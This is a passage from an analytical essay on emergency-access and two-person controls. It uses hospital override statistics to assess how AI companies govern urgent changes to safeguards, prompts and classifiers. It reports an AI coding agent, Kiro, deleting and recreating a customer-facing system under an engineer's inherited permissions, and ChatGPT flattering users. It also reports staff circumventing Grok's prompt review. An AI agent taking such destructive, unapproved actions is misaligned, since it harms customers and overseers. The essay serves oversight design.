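In the best-known study of the problem, *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006), Røstad and Edsberg examined access logs from a hospital whose staff could grant themselves access when the normal rules refused it. They found these exceptions "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and many of the reasons recorded in it were uninformative.

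*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) reports that staff in that study used self-authorization to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and that the 12,298 people who did so were about 45% of users. These figures are secondhand and mentioned only in passing, in a paper about software for detecting suspicious access, so they are best treated as approximate.

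Even if these figures are exactly right, the share of views that were exceptions could be far below half, because a record counts in full if one person opened it this way once. If staff view every record 40 times, and half of the records have a single exceptional view, the share of records is 50% but the share of views is only 1.25%. The figures do show that the practice was widespread, since a few careless people could not have made up 45% of users.

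*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to patient records, cites another Norwegian count from Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009). In one month, staff at eight hospitals in central Norway used a general exception 54,096 times, which was 17% of all record views. At Rikshospitalet, a hospital in Oslo, the figure was similar, at about 15% of opened documents.

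The eight hospitals also had a separate function for true emergencies, which staff used 67 times. Hystad gives this as 0.07% of views, but if 54,096 is 17% of views, the total was about 318,000 and the 67 emergencies were about 0.02%. The emergency share at these hospitals is therefore either 17% or about 0.02%, depending on which function counts as the emergency route. Both functions let users who would otherwise be refused get in by giving a reason, but the general exception is for any legitimate need that the permission system failed to foresee, not only emergencies.

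Hystad then obtained figures from Sørlandet hospital in southern Norway for August and September 2013. Staff made 33,577 exceptional accesses in those two months, or about 550 a day. They labelled 180 of them as emergencies, about three a day. The thesis doesn't give the total number of record views, so the share of views is unknown, but it does break the exceptions down by reason:

| Recorded reason | Accesses | Share of exceptions |
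|---|---|---|
| Internal control and quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Enquiry from someone treating the patient | 6,733 | 20% |
| Finishing work after treatment | 4,844 | 14% |
| Document requests from public bodies, lawyers and insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |
| All other reasons | 4,323 | 13% |

Most of this exception use is office work. Secretaries averaged about 20 exceptions each over the two months, while senior doctors averaged fewer than 8. The 588 secretaries on the system accounted for roughly a third of all exceptions.

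Separating the two functions makes it practical to review every emergency access. The Norwegian guidance *Fact sheet 14 Access control* tells organizations to follow up each one as a nonconformity, a departure from normal procedure that someone has to look into. Sørlandet could do that for three accesses a day but hardly for 550, and the three would have been very hard to find if both kinds had gone into one log.

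These counts are more than a decade old, and the hospitals may have improved since. In November 2025, for example, Sørlandet adopted a new instruction on logging and log checks, Hovind's *Loggføring av aktivitet og kontroll av logger*.

### Misuse or badly fitted permissions?

High use of an emergency route can mean that people are abusing it, or that the normal permissions don't match the work, so honest people need it to do their jobs. A useful test is whether the person would have received permission if they had asked beforehand. A secretary answering an insurer's letter would have, but an employee curious about a neighbour would not.

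By that test, most of the Sørlandet exceptions look like badly fitted permissions. Hystad also surveyed a panel of the hospital's staff. The two problems they ranked highest were that the system failed to recognize many of their legitimate needs for access automatically, and that the list of reasons they then had to choose from often lacked the right one. Røstad's thesis similarly concluded that access rules in hospitals should follow the process of caring for a patient.

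But this reading depends on the recorded reasons, which are not very reliable. Staff who find no suitable option may pick the first one. At Rikshospitalet, a third of the heaviest users of the exception did not choose their reason consciously, according to a study that Hystad cites. Some of the 10,031 accesses recorded as "quality assurance" may therefore have had other purposes.

Norway's auditor general found the same weakness elsewhere. In 2014 Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* examined four hospital trusts, including those in Oslo and Bergen. The preset reasons fit the staff's work poorly, and the record systems accepted any word or character in place of a real explanation. None of the trusts checked its logs systematically on its own initiative, and the few checks they made were mostly at a patient's request. The auditors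 concluded that whether a trust discovered snooping would be almost a matter of chance.

In two Norwegian surveys that Hystad cites, between 13.6% and 17.6% of users said they had read confidential information without a professional reason. A pilot project at Oslo University Hospital seemed to find much less snooping. Software analysed about 7.3 million record lookups and gave 150 of them especially high suspicion scores. Managers followed up 29 of these, or about four per million lookups. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys counted people and the software counted lookups. If one employee in seven snoops once in several years, the share of improper lookups will be tiny. The software also looked for only eight of the 17 suspicious patterns the project had defined, and Hystad thinks the low number needs explaining.

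Improper uses can outnumber real emergencies even when misuse is rare. If 1% of Sørlandet's 33,397 non-emergency exceptions were improper, that would be about 334 in two months, almost twice the number of emergencies, and they would be very hard to spot among the other 99%. Permissions that don't fit people's work are therefore a security problem even when nearly everyone is honest.

The reasons recorded in the Porto log can help a reviewer distinguish misuse from missing authorization. Staff chose urgency for 40% of their break-glass accesses and said that they belonged, or should belong, to the authorized group for another 27%. They typed their own reason for the remaining 33%, and in about half of those cases they wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. A doctor reading the result of a test they ordered is unlikely to be misusing the system. One of the three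 heaviest users gave essentially this reason 124 times, which suggests that the hospital had left that user out of the authorized group.

Another of the three claimed urgency in 134 of 137 accesses. This user may have been a specialist with many urgent cases, or someone who had learned that claiming urgency gave access. Ferreira and colleagues say they can't tell from the log whether the heaviest users were acting improperly or should have been authorized, and they recommend further research, including observation and discussion groups with staff. But the hospital could have checked the claims of the doctor who kept citing a test request by looking at the name on the order, much as Fabbri and LeFevre's software did in Michigan.

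### Taking a drug before the pharmacist's check

Changing an AI setting without approval is more like overriding a medication cabinet than opening a record without permission, which is only loosely similar. Many hospitals keep drugs in locked, computerized cabinets on the ward. Normally a pharmacist checks a prescription before the cabinet releases the drug, but a nurse can override the cabinet to take it sooner. The nurse then skips a second professional's judgement about that particular action, just as an engineer does when lowering a threshold alone.

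Nurses often override automated dispensing cabinets when nothing is urgent. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing cabinet for medicines* (2025), a review of research on the cabinets, reports that many studies looked at unnecessarily frequent overrides. The suspected causes include hospital procedures that don't match the cabinet's rules, confusion about which overrides are allowed, and queues at the cabinet. One of the studies suggests asking nurses for the medical reason for each override, which would help administrators find the faults that make overrides necessary.

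The best-known override took place in 2017 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, whose record logs Yan and colleagues used in their audit game. A doctor had prescribed the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient. The Hospitalist's *Why nurses are raging and quitting after the RaDonda Vaught verdict* recounts how the nurse RaDonda Vaught mistakenly took vecuronium, a powerful paralysing drug, from the cabinet and gave it to Murphey. Murphey died, and a court later convicted Vaught.

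Prosecutors treated the override as reckless and made it part of the basis for a homicide charge, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*. Vaught described it as normal practice. In testimony reported by Michigan Public (2022), she said Vanderbilt had told nurses to use overrides to get past delays while it overhauled its records system. She said nurses could not get even a bag of fluids without one, and that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 in three days.

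Vaught had an obvious interest in presenting overrides as routine. KFF Health News reported that Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that they were. However, a witness at the trial said that the cabinets had technical problems at the time, and some experts said that overrides happen daily at many hospitals. Vaught's account is therefore plausible, but it gives the number of overrides without the total number of withdrawals. The 20 overrides would be 80% of withdrawals if Murphey's nurses took drugs from the cabinet 25 times in those three days, but only 20% if they did so 100 times.

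The prosecution and the defence could both have been right about the override, because a nurse can be careless with a particular override even if the hospital has made overrides routine. An override for a bag of fluids and an override for a paralysing drug each add one to the total, so the overall share of overrides doesn't show whether staff have started to use the emergency route for the most dangerous items as well as the harmless ones.

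Another kind of hospital override has much higher rates, which are easy to mistake for rates of emergency access. Prescribing software may warn a doctor about an allergy or a clash with another drug, and the doctor can dismiss the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average dismissal rates from 46% to 96%. These rates do not measure emergency access, because the doctors were using the normal route and had not skipped anyone's approval. A high override rate also does not necessarily mean misuse. Depending on the study, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the dismissals appropriate.

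### What a low share can hide

A low emergency share is reassuring only if people aren't getting around the control in some other way. In *Nurses' perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets*, 49 of 52 operating-room nurses and 14 of 29 intensive-care nurses agreed that nurses in their unit took drugs every day while someone else was logged in to the cabinet. Override counts would not include this shortcut, and the wrong person's name would appear in the cabinet's log. The Norwegian auditors found that staff at two of the four trusts had lent each other their usernames and passwords.

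One recorded exception can also cover more than one person's access. At the University Hospital of North Norway, when an employee used the general exception to open a record, other staff could open it for 24 hours, including staff in other branches of the hospital. Anyone who did so appeared to be using normal access. The auditors objected that this opened the record to many people who had no part in treating the patient.

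An organization can also lower its share of emergency access by loosening its normal rules. Sørlandet gave staff wider access than it had first wanted, partly because they found the exceptions cumbersome. This was probably sensible for some staff, such as the secretaries, who clearly needed the records. But a hospital that let everyone read everything would have an emergency share of zero and no control over access. Oslo University Hospital planned to adopt a new record system in 2014 without switching on its emergency function, which would also have made the count zero.

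An AI company could produce the same misleading zero by giving its engineers standing access or letting a team share one administrator account. A reviewer who sees the emergency share fall should therefore check whether more people now have standing access.

### Counting in software

Software operators can calculate the share of changes that use an emergency route more reliably than hospitals can, because version control can give them a reliable count of all changes. They still need to specify which check the emergency changes skipped. At Cloudflare, for example, close to 100% of configuration changes skipped a staged rollout by design until late 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how many skipped a colleague's approval.

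A falling count can also mislead. Manual commands on Beekley and Bird's team at Google halved, for instance, but that count has no denominator, and colleagues had presumably approved most of those commands. If a team's emergency commands fell from 20 to 15 while all its manual commands fell from 1,000 to 500, the emergency share would rise from 2% to 3% even though the count fell by a quarter.

Suppose that people at an AI company make 400 changes to production configuration in a month, 12 of them through the emergency route. The company could describe that month in several ways, all of them true:

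| Denominator | Emergency uses | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes, including 3,600 by automated systems | 12 | 4,000 | 0.3% |
| Changes made by people | 12 | 400 | 3% |
| Changes to safeguards | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Loosening changes | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Engineers with access | 9 | 20 | 45% |
| Incidents | 3 | 5 | 60% |

The numbers are invented, but the spread is realistic, because routine changes to feature flags and automated systems can easily outnumber the few changes that matter most. A company that wanted to look careful would publish the 0.3%, but its own reviewers should worry about the 50%, because half of the changes that weakened a safeguard went live on one person's judgement. The 60% is less alarming, because the route is meant for responding to incidents.

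Another measure, based on the Sørlandet figures, is the proportion of emergency uses that had no emergency behind them. At the hospital this was 99.5% of exceptions. If 5 of the AI company's 12 changes have no matching incident, its figure is 42%, and a reviewer should find out what the engineers who made them were trying to do. This measure doesn't depend on how many routine changes the company makes, but it is only reliable if incident records are honest.

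### How far the hospital figures carry over

The 17% emergency share at eight Norwegian hospitals is not a reliable guide to the share at an AI company. Sørlandet had about 6,600 users, who averaged roughly 2.6 exceptions each per month. At that rate, twenty engineers would make about 51 emergency changes a month. If only the accesses that staff labelled as emergencies count, the same engineers would make about one every four months. These estimates differ by a factor of almost 190, even though both assume that engineers behave like hospital staff.

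The hospital figures are probably an imperfect guide to AI companies. A hospital can't know which patients will arrive tonight or which departments they will pass through, so its permissions will always miss some legitimate needs. An AI company usually knows who is on call and which classifiers they look after, so it should be able to fit its permissions to the work much more closely. A share of emergency access as high as the hospitals' would therefore be harder to excuse.

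Engineers may feel a different pressure, however. The Norwegian hospitals' normal rules let most staff open records directly, and the exception was an extra step for people the rules had missed. Two-person control delays every change, even for people entitled to make it, so the emergency route is faster for everyone. Overriding the medication cabinet is also faster than the normal route, so nurses' non-urgent overrides are a better warning for AI companies than the Norwegian record views.

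A bad change to a classifier can affect every user, so a share of emergency access that a hospital can tolerate might be far too high for changes that loosen an AI system's safeguards. But changes leave more evidence: a reviewer can compare the old setting with the new one and often see whether the change made sense, whereas the log of a viewed record doesn't show what the reader did with the information. An AI company should therefore find it easier than a hospital to tell misuse from badly fitted permissions, as long as someone reviews the changes.

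When a company makes few emergency changes, the monthly count can vary widely by chance, a problem the hospitals didn't have. If the true average is two a month and the changes occur independently, the company will have five or more in about 5% of months, or roughly once every year and a half. A manager who saw the count jump from two to five might conclude that engineers were abusing the route when nothing had changed. In practice emergencies come in clusters, because one bad night can require several changes, so the count will vary even more. A company with so few cases would learn more from reading each one than from watching the percentage, and it has time to read them all.

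## What AI companies have disclosed about urgent and unreviewed changes

Much of what AI companies have disclosed about urgent and unreviewed changes comes from their explanations of incidents. xAI has explained three incidents involving its chatbot Grok, and OpenAI has explained one involving ChatGPT. The companies usually say when the change happened and when they fixed it, but they are much vaguer about who approved the change or the fix.

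### Grok in February 2025

Days after xAI released Grok 3, users of the social network X found a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owns xAI. According to eWeek, a user found the line by asking Grok to print its instructions. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help. xAI removed the line after users complained.

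Accounts differ on whether anyone reviewed the change. Nolan mentions only the missing confirmation. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that reviewers missed the change before a larger update went live, and eWeek reports both. Both could be true if the employee put the line into a large update and a colleague approved the whole update without noticing the line.

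The remedy depends on which of these happened. If nobody reviewed the change, xAI needed software that blocks the publication of unapproved prompts. If reviewers missed the line, the company already had a form of two-person control and needed to show reviewers prompt changes separately from the rest of the code.

Babuschkin thought the system was "working as it should" because users could see the prompt and object to it. The public reviewed the change after the fact and caught a line that named the company's owner. A subtler rewording would have been much harder to spot. Users also relied on a chatbot to reproduce its own instructions accurately, and chatbots sometimes make things up.

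In the same week, xAI made another quick prompt change, which it endorsed. Grok had named Trump when users asked who deserved the death penalty. The Decoder reports that staff added an instruction not to comment on such cases and promised a permanent fix once they had found the cause. Both changes were quick responses to embarrassing answers and look much alike from outside, so a reviewer would need a record of who approved each one to tell which was authorized.

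### The change at 3:15 a.m.

On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. For several hours, the bot kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so when users asked about HBO's name changes and a baseball player's salary.

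xAI called the change unauthorized. In the statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, it said that its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that the company ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and did not say who was responsible.

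Neither the February change nor the May one is known to have used a break-glass route. xAI did not claim an emergency in either case, and it said the May change circumvented its review process, but it did not explain how. Someone with administrator rights might have written the new prompt straight to the live system, or approved their own edit. If xAI had an emergency route, someone might have misused it. xAI would need to remove standing access if the prompt was written directly, block self-approval if the editor approved it, and review emergency uses if the emergency route was misused.

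It is unclear from the February incident whether xAI had an effective review process for prompts at the time. The May incident shows that it had one by then, but that at least one person was technically able to bypass it.

xAI promised three remedies:

1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
2. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
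3. It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

### What became of the promises

The first serious test came within two months, when xAI updated code that the Grok bot relied on at about 11 p.m. on July 7. The update added an old set of instructions to the bot's prompt, and the bot went on to post antisemitic remarks. In its full statement, reposted in *Groks instructies*, xAI blamed several of the old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are "politically correct". xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours after the update.

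xAI had partly kept its first promise. Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the instruction about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically. Willison (2025) reported that xAI published its next corrections in mid-July. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, xAI had last updated its collection of prompts in December 2025.

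A manually updated copy shows what the company thinks it is running. A member of the public who checked the copy on the morning of July 8 would not have found the instructions that were causing the trouble.

The second promise would not have prevented the July incident even if xAI had kept it perfectly, because the change was to code that helped put the prompt together rather than to the prompt itself. A better control would compare the complete text the model receives with the last version two people approved, and alert someone if they differ. The same comparison catches unexplained threshold changes after an outage, and it would detect changes caused by a rogue employee or a bug.

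It is unclear whether xAI added the review checks it promised. In July it said it had introduced new "pre-release processes" for the bot, but did not describe them. In its later safety framework, xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards because they instruct models to refuse requests that show clear criminal intent. The framework's information security section covers measures, such as encryption and role-based access, that are meant to stop outsiders from stealing critical model information. Although xAI treats system prompts as a safeguard, it does not say in that section who may edit them.

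There is also little evidence on whether xAI kept the third promise. In its July statement, xAI said that technical staff monitored Grok's behaviour and that user feedback helped a good deal, but it did not mention a round-the-clock team. Staff noticed the bad answers on the morning of July 8 and then took at least three hours to disable the bot. An alert team on duty overnight might have acted sooner, though the worst answers may not have begun until the morning.

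### OpenAI's Sunday-night correction

OpenAI's response to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 is better evidence for letting people act quickly. The company finished releasing the faulty update on a Friday, watched how people used it over the weekend, and had decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the prompt that night, which helped well before the previous model was restored. Restoring that model was slow partly because engineers were trying to avoid introducing new faults.

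Outsiders extracted the prompts from before and after the change. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, shows that the earlier prompt told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, said the company had launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects, and then found an "antidote". OpenAI later gave a fuller account and blamed several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the prompt change was probably only a partial fix.

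The faulty update had probably gone through far more checks than the correction did. It had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a small trial with users. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the trial users liked it, a decision the company later called wrong. A second approver might not have helped, since the people in charge overruled a concern that testers had already raised.

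Still, one good correction does not show that urgent prompt changes are generally safe. The person who changed Grok's prompt in May used the same kind of setting, and that change took effect just as fast. The OpenAI change turned out well because the people making it had spent two days looking at evidence and wanted to fix the problem.

OpenAI does not say who approved the Sunday change, whether it skipped any normal step, or whether anyone reviewed it afterwards. The change may have had full approval, since a team that has been watching a problem all weekend is likely to have a second person available. The company promised six improvements to how it tests, approves and announces updates, such as treating personality problems as a reason to block a launch. None of the six covers who may make an urgent correction when a launch goes wrong.

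### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic has described a strict form of two-person control, but for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model elsewhere without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out the stronger protections that the company adopted when it released Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to the weights has to:

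1. authenticate with a physical security key,
2. give a justification, and
3. get authorization from a second person at the time of the request.

The permission then expires automatically, like Google's time-limited grants. Anthropic expects this to make a single stolen account less likely to expose the weights. It also limits how many accesses its security staff have to watch.

Anthropic does not describe an emergency exception, and it may not need one for weights. Waiting an hour for access to the weights usually just delays research, but waiting an hour to tighten a filter can let an attack continue. We can therefore infer little from the rule for weights about how Anthropic handles urgent changes to a live system.

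Anthropic also tightened its rules for changing code in repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, specific teams own the most critical parts, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, which makes it harder to submit a change under someone else's name. Claude helps review routine changes, especially minor updates to code that people have already approved.

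It is unclear whether these rules cover safeguard settings such as classifier thresholds. They would cover a threshold stored with the security infrastructure, but might not cover one stored in a separate configuration system. Anthropic presents both the rules and the two-party control as ways to prevent theft of the weights. It discusses classifiers separately, under measures against misuse, where it describes how they work and how it improves them.

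The passage on exemptions comes closest to a rule about safeguard settings. Anthropic can exempt a customer from some classifier actions after checking that the organization is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. It reserves the right to turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. The company has not said which of its employees may grant an exemption or whether a second employee has to agree.

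Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks of finding a new jailbreak, depending on how serious it is. It does this partly by having a model generate many variants of the attack and training a classifier on them. Emergency access might be useful in the meantime because an engineer could lower a threshold, an urgent tightening change that one person might reasonably make alone.

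Anthropic's plans for future work include "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and better measuring whether staff resolve exceptions on time. The company had just introduced more than 100 new security controls, so some exceptions were to be expected. They may have nothing to do with emergencies; an exception could be an old laptop that cannot run the required software. Anthropic does not say how many exceptions there were, so readers cannot tell whether the number has fallen since.

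### When an AI agent has an engineer's permissions

An engineer may also let an AI agent make the change. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that in mid-December 2025 engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding tool Kiro change a system that customers used. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* recounts that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours.

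Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* adds that the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally required.

Amazon disputed much of this. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as blaming "user error, not AI error" and calling AI's involvement a coincidence. Amazon said Kiro asks for authorization by default, but this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In its published reply, Amazon described the disruption as extremely limited because it affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers see their spending. The employees had also described a second outage involving another AI tool, but Amazon said the claim of a second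 event affecting AWS was entirely false.

Both sides say the engineer had too much access. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests that it had not been mandatory before. The two sides disagree mainly about whether it matters that an AI tool used the access. A person could have deleted the same environment by typing a command, as Amazon says, but an agent chooses its own steps, so an engineer can agree to a goal, such as fixing a fault, without realizing that the agent will delete the environment to reach it.

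Kiro's default request for authorization probably would not have provided two-person control either, because it seems to go to the engineer running the tool, and the agent does not count as a second person. Amazon's new rule could close this gap, but The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* points out that the company did not say who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access for agents. Because the rule concerns access, a colleague could also approve a session without knowing what the engineer's agent will do in it.

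The Kiro case involved ordinary cloud software, and most of the public details come from anonymous employees and a company defending itself. But the same problem could easily arise with AI settings. An engineer might open a break-glass session and ask an agent to find out why a classifier is blocking too much. If the agent inherits the session, it can change every setting the engineer can, and the log will list each change under the engineer's name.

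A safer arrangement would give the agent its own identity and let it read the settings but not change them. It could then propose a new threshold, which the engineer would check and apply. The reviewer could see which decisions the engineer made and which came from the agent. This would take a minute or two longer in an emergency, but the engineer would at least have read the change before it reached users.

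### What outsiders can count

System prompts are the easiest of these settings for outsiders to track, but most companies do not publish them. The Future of Life Institute found that seven of the nine companies it graded in 2026, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, disclosed no system prompts for their deployed models. Anthropic and xAI were the exceptions. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat systems. The two accounts disagree about xAI, perhaps because by then it had not updated its public prompts for months. OpenAI is a partial exception, because the instructions for its coding tool Codex are public.

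Anthropic's record is the most useful for counting changes. The Future of Life Institute lists 25 updates to the prompts of 13 Claude models, apparently counting the first version of each. The record begins in August 2024, so Anthropic published a little over one version a month. This gives outsiders a rough total for one kind of setting, but they cannot calculate the share of emergency changes because they do not know how many updates were urgent or went live before a second person approved them.

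The text of the prompts gives a few hints about urgent changes. Platformer reports that Drew Breunig reviewed a 17,000-word Claude prompt and found many "hotfixes", short passages that correct problems found after release. One told Claude that Trump was president, because the model's training data ended before the inauguration. A hotfix may have been urgent, but it could also have gone through a slow review with several approvals. Anthropic could settle this by marking each published update as ordinary or urgent and giving its review date.

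Even a complete history of these prompts would leave out a lot. Anthropic's published versions cover its website and mobile apps but not the service that other companies build on, and they omit the descriptions of the tools that Claude can use. They also do not show classifier thresholds or user exemptions, and loosening those could do more harm than a badly worded sentence in a prompt. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. That would help a regulator check the prompt at one moment, but a change made and reversed within a few hours might never appear in the report.

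The companies' safety frameworks deal mainly with larger and slower decisions, such as whether to release a model. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI for not defining who has authority to decide. Both are fair concerns about governance, but resolving them would not show whether an on-call engineer, acting alone, can switch off a classifier.

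Companies have good reason to keep some details private, such as the hours when one person can act alone. Totals are much less sensitive. A company could publish how many emergency changes it made in a quarter, how many of them loosened a safeguard, and how long the slowest review took, without revealing which account an attacker should target.

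## Why emergency routes become routine and what reverses it

The secretaries who used exceptions for office work in Norwegian hospitals were mostly trying to do their jobs. Engineers can develop the same habit. Barrett and colleagues warn that unless a company takes auditing seriously, break-glass use can become "an everyday occurrence" that no longer feels important or urgent. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because the emergency route is often more convenient.

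### A well-meaning engineer's choice

Suppose a change takes *Tn* minutes by the normal route and *Te* minutes by the emergency route. Each minute of delay costs the engineer *c*. Using the emergency route brings a later burden *R*, such as writing an explanation and answering a reviewer's questions. The engineer does better with the emergency route when

*c*(*Tn* − *Te*) > *R*

In an invented case, *c* is 1, the normal route takes 45 minutes, the emergency route takes 5, and the review is a burden equivalent to 30 minutes. The emergency route saves 40 minutes, which is more than the review burden, so the engineer will use it even for routine work. If the company cuts the normal route to 20 minutes, the saving falls to 15 and the engineer will wait for approval.

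Engineers would still use the emergency route in real emergencies, because if each minute of an attack costs 10, the route saves 150 even after the cut. *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, by Adkins, Valchev and colleagues, describes roughly this goal when it calls break-glass procedures "a last resort, not a convenient alternative".

Dividing *R* by the minutes saved gives the value of *c* above which an engineer switches to the emergency route. This threshold is 0.75 with the 45-minute normal route and 2 with the 20-minute one. The company could also raise the threshold to 2 by keeping the normal route at 45 minutes and increasing the burden of review to 80. But then people doing routine work would wait 45 minutes instead of 20, and people handling real emergencies would face much more work afterwards.

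The burden also depends on whether the review takes place. Suppose reviewers can handle 6 uses a month. At 6 uses, every use is reviewed, and an engineer can expect the full burden of 30. At 24, only one use in four is reviewed, and the expected burden falls to 7.5, which is less than the 15 an engineer saves by skipping even the faster normal route. The same company could therefore stay at 6 uses a month or at 24, depending on whether it started below or above 12. Once the habit has formed, faster approval may change little until the company also reviews a larger share of the uses.

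The model leaves out the harm a bad change could do to users, because an engineer in a hurry may not think about it. It also treats *c* and *R* as fixed, although both depend on what the engineer's colleagues consider normal.

### How shortcuts come to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people at NASA came to accept the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The fault was in the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between sections of the booster rockets. Vaughan (1997) explains in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that engineers had expected no damage to the seals. When they first found some, they concluded that a second seal would serve as a backup and accepted the risk, and that decision became a precedent. By mid-1985 the seals were eroding on every flight, and engineers took this to confirm that they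 understood the problem.

This is the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually reinterpret a sign of danger as acceptable. NASA's engineers accepted a little more risk each time, and no single decision looked unusual. Vaughan found that managers had followed every launch rule. The engineers who objected the night before the Challenger launch had recommended earlier flights.

NASA repeated the pattern with insulating foam that broke off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the shuttle. In 2003 a piece hit Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke apart on its return. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers had taken earlier damage that caused no catastrophe as evidence that it was safe to keep flying. The board compares their idea of normal experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to fit ever larger problems.

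A run of harmless emergency changes can mislead a company in the same way. If each change made alone had a 1% chance of causing serious harm, a team would get through 50 of them without serious harm about 60% of the time.

People can also start to treat less urgent problems as emergencies. An engineer might first use the emergency route during an attack, then to stop false refusals that are annoying a large customer, then to prepare for a sales demonstration, and finally to fix a typo. Each case seems only slightly less urgent than the one before. New colleagues see this and learn that a demonstration counts as an emergency. Once everyone does it, nobody is embarrassed to explain it at the weekly meeting, so *R* falls as well.

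Beekley and Bird's rule permits breaking the glass only when an incident is urgent and the approval service is unavailable, so it would exclude the sales demonstration. The rule is practical for their team because approval is normally quick. At a company where approval takes 45 minutes, the same rule would force an engineer to wait for approval while an attack continued.

The shuttle cases cannot show how often a tolerated shortcut leads to disaster, because investigators studied them only after disasters had occurred. NASA also formally accepted the damage, whereas a team can start using its emergency route routinely without anyone deciding to allow it. The comparison is closer when a team reviews and clears each use separately at a weekly meeting, because the board found that NASA had examined foam strikes one at a time and had no systematic procedure for spotting trends. A team could avoid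 this by reviewing the last three months of emergency uses along with the new ones at each meeting.

### When approval becomes a formality

Normal approval can decay too, and then an engineer loses little by skipping it. Before each shuttle flight, NASA collected signatures from everyone responsible, but the board thought this made no one accountable in practice. Vaughan found that engineers also took comfort in believing that if they had followed every rule, they had done everything they could for safety. The author and approver of a threshold change may likewise each rely on the other to check the number.

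Some research on software suggests that formal approval often adds delay without preventing failures. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a research programme on how organizations deliver software, finds that approval by a senior manager or an outside committee slows delivery. It found no evidence that more formal outside review is associated with fewer failed changes. A passage from the 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, says that organizations with outside approval also took longer to restore service, and that such approval is worse than having no approval process.

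These findings are correlations, and fragile systems may lead organizations to add committees. They also concern approval from outside the team, which DORA (2019) recommends replacing with review by colleagues, backed by automated checks. Review by a colleague is still two-person control. A count of failed changes would also probably miss a malicious change that worked as intended. The research supports removing committee approval for threshold changes, but it gives little reason to remove the second engineer.

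Adkins and colleagues want reviewers to be free to decline or reassign a review if they lack the context to judge it. They also want companies to document when reviewers may refuse, so that a refusal does not seem personal. A company could check whether approvers examine changes by counting how often they refuse or question one. It could also occasionally submit a faulty change on a test system, such as a threshold moved in the wrong direction, and see whether the approver notices. If approvers rarely notice, sending more changes back to them will achieve little.

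### Making the normal route faster

Faster approval is the most attractive remedy in the model because it helps people doing routine work without making emergencies harder, but approval may not be the slow part. Suppose the 45 minutes consist of 10 minutes waiting for a colleague and 35 minutes of staged rollout. Cutting approval to 1 minute leaves 36 minutes, so the emergency route still saves 31 minutes, just above the burden of 30. The company would have to shorten the rollout too, perhaps with better health checks on the first few servers.

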